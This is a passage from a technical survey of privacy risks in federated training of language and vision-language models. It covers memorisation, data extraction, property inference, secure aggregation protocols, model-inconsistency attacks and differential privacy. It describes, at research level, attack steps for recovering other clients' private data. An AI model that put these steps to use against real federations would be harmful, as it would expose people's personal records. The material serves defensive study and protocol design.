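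As Pinto and colleagues reduced image resolution in steps, the number of answers Donut had memorised rose from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756, or 16% of the total. When a model can't read small text, memorising the answer may be the easiest way to lower its loss. Clients that reduce image resolution to save memory or time could therefore increase this leak.

Extracting answers depended more on having the exact question than on having an exact copy of the page. Many answers could still be extracted after small rotations and changes in brightness, but rewording the question reduced the number considerably. Donut still gave 26 memorised answers when the researchers removed all text from the page, but only four when they paired the question with an unrelated page. Someone who has a blank copy of a form and can guess the question may therefore recover some of what another person wrote on it.

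The best defence was to add each page to the training data a second time, with the answer covered and "answer not present" as the correct response. This reduced the number of memorised answers to two for Donut and zero for the other models, and made all of them more accurate. Pinto and colleagues warn that it gives no guarantee against better attacks. The refusal might also help an attacker with membership inference, by indicating that the page was in the training data.

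A model can also absorb details that are irrelevant to the questions it is trained to answer. Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, printed invented usernames and ID numbers on the images used to train LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL with LoRA. They also showed the models images containing only a username and examined the models' internal vectors. A simple classifier applied to Qwen-VL's vectors could distinguish usernames in the training images from new ones with 85.5% accuracy before the LoRA training and more than 90% after it.

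The original model scored so highly because each group contained only five usernames, which the classifier could learn from the images, so only the increase is evidence of memorisation. The classifier also scored over 90% when the question was about the missing ID number, but the visible username may explain that result too. When Ju and colleagues asked the model for the ID number directly, it never gave the right one.

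### Extracting text after federated training

Two studies from 2025 tried to extract training data from text-only models trained with federated learning. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on emails from the energy company Enron. Four clients trained for 60 rounds, using each email only once. After each round, the researchers gave the shared model the first 80% of an email that a client had just trained on and let it write the rest. The table gives the percentage of completions that almost exactly matched the original, with a ROUGE-L score above 95 out of 100.

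| Rounds | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 21–30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Larger models leaked more, and leakage increased in later rounds. The comparison by size is slightly uneven because the largest model belongs to the older Llama 2 family and the others to Llama 3. Gradient inversion, by contrast, becomes harder as training progresses. Longer training may therefore make individual updates harder to invert while the shared model memorises more.

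A manual check found more leakage of personal details than these low percentages suggest. In the 30% of completions closest to the originals, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 14 of 84 items such as names and phone numbers after round 3, and 44 of 118 after round 60. These counts overstate the risk for a typical email, because the researchers chose the completions by comparing them with the originals, which an attacker couldn't do.

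The attacker does not always need part of the email. When the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model only a marker for the start of a text, 4 of the 30 texts it produced contained an exact match with private data. Some of the published examples are automated messages, such as confirmations of share purchases. These may be easier for a model to reproduce than a personal letter because many emails follow the same template.

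Clients have an advantage over users because they see successive versions of the model. Guo, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities two consecutive versions gave each possible next token, and favoured tokens whose probability had risen. This increased leakage by 13.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA reduced leakage, especially in the two smallest models, but those models also learned the training data poorly.

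### One client extracting another's personal data

In *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five simulated clients trained language models on Chinese legal documents with LoRA for ten rounds. One client then tried to extract personal details that appeared in another client's documents but not in its own. It prompted the shared model with the passages that came just before names, addresses and similar details in its own documents.

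With about 71,000 of these passages, the attack recovered between 20% and 31% of the victim's 8,870 items, depending on the model. The researchers then added every shorter version of each passage, which gave 3 million openings and about 45 million queries. The share recovered rose to 56.2% for Qwen1-8B, and to 56.6% after the attacker trained its copy further on its own data.

Most of what the attack recovered did not come from the federated training. Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the original models, which had never trained on the clients' documents. With the largest set of openings, the original Qwen model produced 4,919 of the victim's items, or 55%. With the smaller set, the original Baichuan2-7B model produced 2,566 items, and the federated version produced 2,568.

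Hu and colleagues suggest that the original models had already been trained on these public legal documents. Lucky guesses are another likely explanation. A birthday counts as recovered if the model produces that date for any opening, even without linking it to a person. Eighty years contain only about 29,000 dates, so millions of queries would produce many real birthdays by chance.

Masking the personal details in the training documents lowered coverage only from 22.9% to 22.7%, which supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues also attacked two models that they say had not been trained on Chinese legal documents, and recovered 23% and 26% of the items. They gave no scores for those models before federated training, so these results don't rule out guessing.

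The federated models produced some items that the original models had not. For Qwen with the largest set of openings, there were 554 such items, while 308 others came only from the original model. Part of the 554 is probably chance, because the attack samples its outputs at random and two runs on the same model would also differ.

A separate test by Hu and colleagues gives better evidence of memorisation. They gave each model the beginning of a training document and measured how much its continuation differed from the original. Across five legal tasks and three federated training methods, the federated models reproduced the text less accurately than a model trained on the pooled data, but more accurately than one not trained on that data. Averaging the clients' models seems to reduce memorisation without eliminating it. FedSGD with all clients taking part would not reduce it, since it matches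 centralised training.

These text results may not fully apply to vision-language models. A text-only model usually learns to predict every word of an email, but a LLaVA-type model learns to predict only the answers. Prompting it is therefore more likely to reveal answers and captions than questions or images. Pinto and colleagues confirmed that answers are at risk.

### Inferring a trait unrelated to the task

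In property inference, the attacker learns something about a client's data that the model was never meant to learn. Melis and colleagues showed how one client can do this to another without departing from the protocol:

1. The attacker collects its own examples with and without a trait, such as photographs of people with and without glasses.
2. In each round, it calculates the gradients that the current shared model produces for batches of each kind.
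3. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. It subtracts its own contribution from the latest change in the shared model and gives the remainder to the classifier.

The researchers tested this with two clients that trained a small image-only network to recognise gender. The attack detected batches of images showing people in sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0, and people in ordinary glasses with an AUC of 0.94, although neither trait was closely related to gender in the data. The network's early layers had learned to separate images by such traits.

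The attack can also detect photographs of a particular person. For three of the five people tested, it did so with an AUC above 0.8 even when half the batch showed other people. In text-only models that rated reviews, it recognised each of ten authors with an AUC above 0.95 when that author had written 30% of a batch. A client that followed the model over time could see when a particular person first appeared in another client's photographs.

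An attacker can strengthen the signal by training its own copy of the model to recognise the trait as well as perform the main task. Its updates then push the shared model to separate data with the trait more clearly from data without it. Other clients would have difficulty noticing because the attacker sends no malformed messages.

More clients make the attack harder, because the attacker sees only their combined changes. For image models, the AUC fell once there were more than about a dozen clients, but with 30 clients the attacker could still recognise many of the review authors. Even if the attacker detects a trait in a larger federation, they may not be able to tell which client's data has it.

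## How secure aggregation hides each client's update in a sum

In the plain protocol, the server sees each client's update separately, while other clients see only the updates' combined effect on the shared model. Secure aggregation limits the server to that combined effect too. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues described the most influential protocol of this kind in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it at Google for phones that often lose their connection and can reach each other only through the server. The protocol adds up lists of numbers, so it works the same way for any kind of model.

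### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modular, meaning numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and numbers wrap around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 45, and clients 2 and 3 share 61.

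| Client | Value | Masks | Total | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +30, +45 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 7 | −30, +61 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 9 | −45, −61 | −97 | 3 |

The server adds 80, 38 and 3 to get 121, which wraps around to 21. This is the sum of the three values, because the masks cancel. The server cannot work out the separate values, because other combinations of values and masks fit the same messages. For example, values of 10, 2 and 9 with masks of 30, 40 and 66 would also produce 80, 38 and 3.

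In a real update, the client converts each parameter's change to a whole number and masks each one separately. A mask is therefore as long as the update, and sending one to every other client would use a lot of bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to derive a shared secret from public messages. Both clients then expand this short secret into the same long series of random-looking numbers, which serves as the mask. The server passes on the public messages but cannot derive the secret from them.

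### Clients that drop out

If client 3 loses its connection before sending its number, the server has only 80 + 38 = 118, which wraps around to 18. The correct total for the other two is 12, but the masks 45 and 61 have not cancelled. To remove them, the server needs client 3's secret key.

Each client prepares for this by splitting its key into shares and giving one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, but $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. With $t = 2$, for example, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a different point on that line. Two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through only one known point could cross the axis at any height. Larger values of $t$ use curves instead of lines.

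This creates a new problem if client 3 was only slow. When its late message, 3, arrives, the server already knows the masks and can add back 45 and 61. The total is 109, which wraps around to client 3's value, 9. A malicious server could cause this deliberately by falsely claiming that a client has dropped out.

In Bonawitz and colleagues' solution, each client also adds a mask of its own and shares the secret behind that mask too. If client 3's own mask is 52, it sends 55, and removing the two shared masks leaves 61. The remaining clients help the server remove client 3's shared masks if it dropped out, or its own mask if it did not. An honest client never helps remove both.

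### Collusion, fake clients and small groups

The threshold $t$ has to be high enough that the server cannot collect both secrets by telling different clients different things. Against a server acting alone, it must be more than half the number of clients. Against a server that cooperates with just under a third of the clients, it must be more than two thirds. For ten clients, Bonawitz and colleagues' formulas give the following:

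| Adversary | Threshold | Dropouts the protocol can handle | Other clients' updates in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server alone | 6 | 4 | at least 6 |
| Server and up to 3 clients | 7 | 3 | at least 4 |

Clients that cooperate with the server can always subtract their own updates from the sum, so the group must include enough other clients to hide each remaining update. With two clients per round, as in the invoice federation, if one cooperates with the server, the server can recover the other's update exactly.

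Fake clients are a greater danger, because a server that invents every participant except one knows all the masks and holds all the shares. To prevent this, either clients need a trusted register that links each key to a real participant, or the server must pass on the keys honestly. Ten hospitals could call each other to check their keys, but millions of phone users would need an independent organisation to run the register.

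The version of the protocol that guards against malicious servers also has an extra round, in which clients sign the list of those still taking part. The protocol protects privacy, but a dishonest client can still distort the sum with false values or make the aggregation fail.

### The cost for different sizes of update

Masking makes uploads larger for two reasons. Each number needs extra bits so that the sum doesn't wrap around. For example, 16-bit values need 20 bits with ten clients and 26 bits with 1,000. Each client also exchanges keys and shares with the others, which adds about 224 bytes per other client, regardless of the update's size. The table applies Bonawitz and colleagues' communication formula to the earlier examples for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

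| What clients train | Unprotected update | With 10 clients | With 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 soft prompts | 131 KB | 166 KB | 437 KB |
| LoRA, 64 pairs of matrices | 17 MB | 21 MB | 27 MB |
| Full model | 14 GB | 17.5 GB | 23 GB |

Computation also grows with the size of the update and the number of clients. In a 2017 prototype that used a single processor core, a client in a group of 500 took 0.85 seconds to process 100,000 numbers and spent most of that time generating masks. At that rate, a client in a group of ten would need about a second for the LoRA update and 16 minutes for the full model.

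The server's computing time depends mainly on how many clients drop out, because the server has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining one. With 1,000 clients each sending 100,000 numbers, the server took 5 seconds when every client stayed and almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

Secure aggregation therefore adds little overhead to LoRA training in a small group of institutions. It rules out FlexLoRA in its usual form but works with FedAdam, which needs only the combined update.

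### One message per client

With pairwise masks, clients have to wait for each other, because no one can mask an update before knowing who else is taking part. If ten phones become available every second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and the first ones may have disconnected by then. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, a protocol from Google presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, reduced each client's part to a single message. A small committee, which can consist of other phones, helps the server decrypt the sum:

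1. The committee publishes an encryption key.
2. Each client encrypts its update with a new key of its own, encrypts that key with the committee's key, and sends both to the server.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. The committee helps the server decrypt the sum of the keys, which unlocks the sum of the updates.

As a simplified example, suppose the clients with values 5, 7 and 9 add keys of 20, 33 and 41. They send 25, 40 and 50, which add up to 115, or 15 after wrapping around at 100. The committee reveals only that the keys add up to 94. Subtracting 94 from 15 gives −79, which wraps around to 21.

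The committee's work does not depend on the size of the update, which suits large models. For an update of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads less than 500 KB and the server computes for about 0.4 seconds per client.

With Willow, clients no longer need a register of each other's keys, but they have to trust that most of the committee is honest and won't cooperate with the server. To guard against a malicious server, a second group checks that each client's update is counted only once. Neither group can tell whether a client is real, so a server could still surround one client with fake ones and subtract their updates from the sum to find the real one. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding random noise to limit what the server learns this way.

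A dishonest client working with the server could also submit the negative sum of the other clients' encrypted keys, cancelling them and leaving only the next client's key. Willow therefore requires each client to prove that it knows the key it encrypted. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap in the original security argument and showed that these proofs need a stronger property to rule out the attack. It also reduced the work of checking the server. With 8 million clients, the committee can check a proof of less than 60 KB in under a second, whereas in Willow the committee's total work grows in proportion to the number of clients.

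*OPA* (2024), a competing one-message protocol, questions whether Willow suits training over many rounds, because Willow's committee members need two rounds of preparation. As long as its members stay the same, the committee can reuse its key for several sums, so it doesn't have to prepare a new one each time. OPA's committee members need no preparation. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that OPA's server can calculate the sum as soon as enough messages arrive, so slow clients do not delay it.

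Daly and colleagues report that Google trained models on phones using both Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol and Willow, along with random noise, before it switched to uploading encrypted data.

In May 2026, Google announced another one-message protocol. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how small committees of phones help decrypt a sum that already includes random noise. The server runs the protocol inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can prove which code it is running. The individual contributions stay encrypted even if an attacker breaks into the hardware.

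Google built this system to collect statistics rather than train models. Its first use is to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content, works on people's phones. The cryptography adds up lists of numbers, so it could in principle add up model updates, but Gascón and Raykova report no such use.

### The sum as one large batch

None of these protocols hides the sum itself. If each client takes one training step, the sum of their gradients equals the gradient of one large batch containing all their examples. Secure aggregation therefore protects against gradient inversion about as well as a large batch does.

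Secure aggregation can protect images considerably. Badiya and colleagues' attack on LoRA needs individual updates, and its reconstructions were already poor for a single client with 32 images. Secure aggregation helps less when the sum contains few examples. If ten clients each contribute one short text, the sum still covers only a small batch for an attack such as DAGER. If clients train the word-embedding table, the server can also see that someone in the group used a certain word, but not who.

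Other clients can calculate the sum too. If the server takes a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the average gradient is

$$g = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are two successive shared models. A client that took part can then subtract its own gradient. Encrypting the uploads does not prevent this, because the clients need the new model to continue training.

### Recovering other clients' sentences

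Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an honest-but-curious client can recover exact sentences from this sum. They attacked text-only models in which clients trained all the parameters. After subtracting its own gradient, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the words the other clients used, by checking which rows of the embedding table have a nonzero gradient.
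2. It builds possible sentences from these words. The output layer's gradient for each word contains the model's internal vectors for the passages that came before it. The attacker extends a partial sentence with words that fit these vectors and that the model considers likely.
3. It calculates the gradient each sentence would produce. It accepts a sentence only if the gradients for at least three of its words, including one near the end, appear in the sum at almost the same strength.
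4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and starts again with what remains. It stops when it finds no new sentences.

The last step works because the gradients of sentences already recovered can hide weaker gradients. In one test on Pythia-160M, four other clients had each trained on 32 short film-review extracts. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 texts exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false recoveries.

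Those texts contained up to 2,048 tokens. DAGER's test stops working when the number of tokens reaches the model's hidden dimension, which was 768. Shrikanth and colleagues avoid this limit by using a wider layer to separate the words' contributions. The number of different words then matters more than the total number of tokens. Overall, they report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Text recovered from the Enron emails included names, phone numbers and a street address.

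Recovery declined as the sums grew. With 512 film-review texts, the attack recovered 41% to 43%, and in the largest tests, with up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero. Precision, the share of sentences accepted by the attack that are real, also fell with longer texts. It was 80% for emails of up to 64 tokens and 66.7% for emails of up to 96, despite the 100% claimed in the paper's abstract.

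The older attacks that Shrikanth and colleagues tested for comparison recovered no sentences exactly, even from small sums. This does not contradict the high scores in those attacks' own papers, because the tests differed in several ways:

- DAGER cannot recover the last token of a text, so even an otherwise perfect result did not count as exact. Shrikanth and colleagues also stopped long searches and counted them as zero.
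- FILM mainly looks for one sentence in a batch and relies on what the model has memorised. They ran it on models that had not yet trained on the private text.
- For SOMP, they had no access to the original code and wrote their own version.

Their attack also did better in almost all settings on measures that give credit for partial recovery, so the advantage is probably real. But a score of zero makes the older attacks look weaker than they are.

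Clipping the gradients made no difference to the attack, which still recovered 100 of the 128 film-review texts. Every level of random noise tested stopped it completely. Both defences were tested on only one model and one set of texts, and the attack was not adapted to noise. An adapted attack might tolerate some noise, as TIGER did.

FedAdam also stopped the attack. In the first round, FedAdam divides each entry of the combined gradient by roughly its own size, which leaves little more than its sign. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

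They also report that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of learning rates and numbers of local steps. This is surprising, because extra local steps made image reconstruction much harder in other studies, and their description of the attack assumes a single gradient from each client.

The attack's main limitation is that its full version requires the two parts of each transformer block to work in parallel, as they do in Pythia and GPT-J. In GPT-2 and Llama, one part follows the other. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences from GPT-2, 38 of them exactly right, and found none in sums of 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32.

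LLaVA's language model has the same sequential design as Llama, so the full attack would not work on it. As with DAGER, the attacker would also need the image that came before the question. Clients that apply LoRA only to attention matrices don't send the gradients that the attack uses to find and check sentences.

### Separating one client over many rounds

A server can sometimes work out individual updates by comparing sums from rounds with different participants. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 always send 5, 7 and 9. If clients 1 and 2 take part in the first round, 2 and 3 in the second, and 1 and 3 in the third, the server gets sums of 12, 16 and 14, which are enough to solve for each client's value.

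*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack based on this idea, which uses records of how often each client took part. Inference attacks often failed on sums from tens or hundreds of clients, but they succeeded once the server had separated the updates. The disaggregation attack tolerated significant noise and also worked with federated averaging.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, point out that the attack requires the server to send the same model in every round and clients to train on the same data each time. Phones that take part only once are not at risk. The attack also fails if all clients join every round, because the server then gets the same equation each time. Clients that take part in many rounds with different partners are the most exposed.

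The server can test membership without recovering whole updates. In the attack from *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), the server separates only the features that its membership test uses, which was more accurate than separating everything. It trains a new test for each round and combines the results.

### Sending clients different models

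A malicious server can avoid this work by controlling what goes into the sum. Pasquini and colleagues showed that the server can send the normal model to one client and send everyone else a disabled model that produces a gradient of zero on any data. In the earlier example, the server would receive the sum 5 + 0 + 0. The attack takes one round per victim and works with any number of clients. It doesn't break the cryptography, since the server still learns only the sum.

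LoRA could make this attack easier. The gradient of each of its two matrices is multiplied by the other matrix, so if the server sets both matrices to zero, both gradients are zero and stay zero through every local step. The model still behaves like the original pretrained one. This follows from the equations given earlier, but Pasquini and colleagues did not test it.

Clients could easily notice an update that consists only of zeros, so Pasquini and colleagues designed a second attack that changes very little. The server alters the victim's model so that two chosen parameters have a nonzero gradient only if a certain image is in the batch. It also ensures that these parameters always have a zero gradient for all other clients. The two parameters' values in the sum then show whether the victim trained on that image.

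In tests on a small image-only network, the attack detected the target image every time it was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case. Half of the tests used batches without the image, so 99% accuracy means that similar-looking images caused a false alarm in about 2% of those batches.

There are several possible defences:

- Clients can refuse to continue if their whole update is zero. If enough of them do, the server cannot remove the victim's masks. This does not detect the second attack.
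- Clients can sign the model fingerprints described earlier, so that the server can pass them on but not change them. Comparing them can take an extra round.
- Clients can calculate each mask from both their shared secret and the model they received. If two clients have different models, their masks don't cancel. In the first example, client 1 might use masks of 12 and 70 instead of 30 and 45, and the server would get a meaningless 28 instead of 21. This needs no extra round.

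The last two defences require a trusted register of keys, and neither stops a server that sends the same altered model to everyone. Such a server could use the second attack to learn that someone in the group has the image, but not who.

They are also hard to combine with training in which clients work at their own pace. The server then deliberately adds up updates from different versions of the model, so a difference between two clients' models is not a sign of an attack. Willow allows this kind of training, and its clients share no pairwise masks to tie to the model.

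## How differential privacy limits what training can reveal

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum and the finished model can still reveal someone's data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training, so that the result would probably have looked much the same without any one person's data. The limit holds against every attack, including future ones. But the noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups of clients.

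### What epsilon promises

A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. Researchers usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records, because a method that published one randomly chosen record in full could otherwise meet the definition. Post-processing, meaning anything that anyone later computes from the result, cannot weaken the guarantee.

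The definition limits membership inference. An attacker answers "member" for a certain set of training results, so the attacker's true-positive rate is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit. The table shows the tighter limit, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attack can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | At a 1% false-positive rate |
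|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 10 therefore guarantees almost nothing about membership, but it can still limit reconstruction. If an invoice contains a random eight-digit number, an attacker has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, training on the invoice can raise this chance to at most 0.022%, plus $\delta$. A diagnosis with ten equally likely values is much easier to guess. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker's chance can rise from 10% to 27%, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ there is no useful limit.

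Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If a model learns that a certain shadow on an X-ray usually means pneumonia, anyone can apply that fact to a patient whose data was never in the training set.

### One photograph, one patient or one hospital

A "record" in the definition can mean a photograph, a person or a whole institution. This choice is called the unit of privacy, and an $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without it. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) protects one image-text pair, and notes that a person with several pairs gets a weaker guarantee.

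When a guarantee for single records is extended to a group of $k$ records, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k$ times as large and $\delta$ grows even faster. Suppose a hospital protects each X-ray with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For a patient with ten X-rays, the same guarantee gives only $\varepsilon = 10$ and a $\delta$ of about 0.13. A guarantee for single records also doesn't stop an attacker from inferring a trait that many of a client's records share.

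If the unit is a whole hospital, the guarantee covers everything that hospital contributes. It also covers each patient, but $\varepsilon$ can double because changing one patient's data amounts to removing one version of the hospital's data and adding another.

A patient treated at three hospitals appears in three clients' data, so neither guarantee covers that person as a single unit. The hospitals could limit each patient's total influence, but they would first have to match their records, which would reveal who was treated where. Similarly, a guarantee for each phone protects its owner, but a person may also appear in photographs on many friends' phones.

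### Clipping, summing and adding noise

To protect whole clients, a federation limits how much each client can change the sum, then adds enough noise to hide a change of that size:

1. Each client measures the length of its update $u_k$. If this exceeds a limit $C$, the client clips the update to length $C$.
2. The server, or a secure aggregation protocol, adds up the clipped updates.
3. Someone adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
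4. The server divides by the number of clients, $n$.

As a formula, the noisy average is

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_k u_k \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

For example, with a limit of $C = 1$, an update of (3, 4) has length 5 and is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while an update of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Removing either client changes the sum by at most 1. Ordinary federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more data, which could push their contributions over the limit, so every client has to count equally here.

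To protect single records, a client instead clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

Lowering the limit $C$ distorts the updates more, but raising it requires more noise. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) measured this trade-off on the vision-language model Qwen-VL, although the private data were examples in the prompt, not training data. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a limit of 1 gave 50.4% accuracy on questions about photographs, and accuracy fell gradually at higher limits.

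### Adding up the rounds

A convenient way to measure privacy loss is zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which uses a single number, $\rho$. For one release with Gaussian noise,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, setting $\sigma = 1$ gives $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 5.3$, while setting $\sigma = 5$ gives $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.98$.

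Converting $\rho$ to a single $\varepsilon$ makes the protection look weaker than it is. With $\sigma = 1$, an attacker who knows everything except whether one client took part must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can detect the client more than 9.2% of the time, but the bound from $\varepsilon = 5.3$ alone would allow a detection rate of over 99%.

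The values of $\rho$ for successive rounds add up. If a client takes part in 100 rounds with $\sigma = 1$, its total $\rho$ is 50 and $\varepsilon$ is 98. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 5.3 would require ten times as much noise in every round.

Random sampling reduces $\varepsilon$, provided that the attacker doesn't know which records each round used. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, training took 240 steps with $\sigma = 0.79$, and each step used a random sample of about 4% of the records. By the formulas above, $\varepsilon$ would be about 298 if every record took part in every step, but with sampling it was 10.

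Such sampling is difficult with phones, because they join training when they happen to be idle and charging. Daly and colleagues report that Google instead used DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which does not require this sampling. The current model depends on the running total of all updates, so DP-FTRL is designed to reduce the noise in that total.

In a simple version, the server computes noisy sums of the updates from single rounds, pairs of rounds, groups of four, and so on. The total after seven rounds then combines the sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 to 6, and round 7, so it contains three portions of noise instead of seven. Each update enters several sums, so each sum needs more noise, but the method still helps in long training runs. Over 1,024 rounds in which each client takes part once, the total near the end has at most about a third as much noise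 as it would with separate noise in every round.

### Who adds the noise

Adding noise protects only against parties that see the result afterward. The table compares three arrangements for 1,000 clients with the same $\sigma$ and $C$.

| Who adds the noise | Whom it protects against | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | Other clients and users of the model | $\sigma C$ |
| The clients jointly, under secure aggregation | Also an honest-but-curious server | $\sigma C$ |
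| Each client alone | Also a malicious server | $32\,\sigma C$ |

The first arrangement is the simplest and gives the most accurate models, but clients must trust the server to add the noise. In the third, each client adds full noise to its own update, so the sum of 1,000 updates contains $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times as much noise. But the guarantee holds even if the server has altered the model, because the client limits the size of its update and adds noise whatever model it receives.

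When 1,000 clients add noise jointly, each adds only $1/\sqrt{1000}$ of the full standard deviation, and these portions add up to the full amount in the sum. If many clients drop out, the sum has too little noise unless the others allowed for this. Fake clients are a worse problem, because if a server invents 999 of the 1,000 clients, only the real client's small portion of noise protects its update. With $\sigma = 1$ for the whole group, that client's $\rho$ would be 500. Daly and colleagues describe defending against fake clients at large scale as an open problem.

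They also report that joint noise has been hard to use in practice. Google trained a model for selecting text on Android phones this way, but without random sampling the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google could only test whether the model had memorised planted secrets. DP-FTRL is also hard to run jointly because someone has to keep track of the noise from earlier rounds.

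### Why small groups struggle

Noise goes into every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, $d$. After averaging, it is about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{n}$$

The LoRA update described earlier has 8.4 million parameters, and the square root of that number is about 2,900. With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the noise has a length of 2.9 for 1,000 clients and 0.029 for 100,000. The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1.

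| What clients train | 10 clients | 1,000 clients | 100,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 soft prompts | 26 | 0.26 | 0.0026 |
| LoRA, 64 pairs of matrices | 290 | 2.9 | 0.029 |
| Full 7-billion-parameter model | 8,400 | 84 | 0.84 |

Training is easier than these ratios suggest, because most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the useful update, and noise from different rounds partly cancels. But noise 290 times as long as the largest possible signal would still require tiny steps and very many rounds, each of which would weaken the privacy guarantee. Daly and colleagues' successful examples come from phones, where many clients can share the noise. Ten hospitals that want to hide the participation of a whole hospital are too few to share it in this way.

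Hospitals can still protect single records. If each hospital has 10,000 images and all of them count in a round, the noise is shared among 100,000 records and its length falls to 0.029. Even if each hospital adds its own full noise to avoid trusting the server, the length is only about 0.09. Protecting single records is more practical for small groups of institutions, but it gives less protection to patients with many images and very little to the hospital as a whole.

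Constant noise has another drawback that collecting more data does not remove. In ordinary training, gradients shrink as the model approaches the best solution, but the added noise does not. For a simplified type of loss, Ren and Zhang prove that the upper bound on the remaining error grows with the square of both the clipping limit and the noise multiplier, and stays above zero however long training lasts. A smaller learning rate reduces this error but slows training.

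### Private training of CLIP

Contrastive models such as CLIP are harder to train privately because each image-text pair serves as a negative example for the others in its batch, so removing one pair changes the loss of every other pair. With a batch of $B$ pairs, clipping each pair's gradient to norm $C$ only limits one pair's influence to $(2B+1)C$, which is more than 16,000 times $C$ for a batch of 8,192.

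An earlier method, DP-CLIP, clips the gradient of the whole batch. This limits one pair's influence to $2C$, but it also limits the useful signal to $C$, however large the batch is. Li and colleagues' method, DP-GCL, randomly divides the batch into groups of about 16, compares images and captions only within each group, and clips each group's gradient separately. Each pair affects only one group, so its influence is still at most $2C$, but the signals from 512 groups can add up.

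A CLIP model with about 151 million parameters was trained using LoRA on data held in one place. The unit of privacy was one image-text pair. The table shows how often the correct caption was among the model's ten highest-ranked captions for an image.

| Data | Before training | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (PEDES) | 15.5% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 87.9% |
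| Pedestrians (RSTPReid) | 15.3% | 25.9% | 38.0% | 53.3% |
| Fashion products | 3.5% | 11.9% | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Radiology images (ROCO) | 20.5% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 58.3% |

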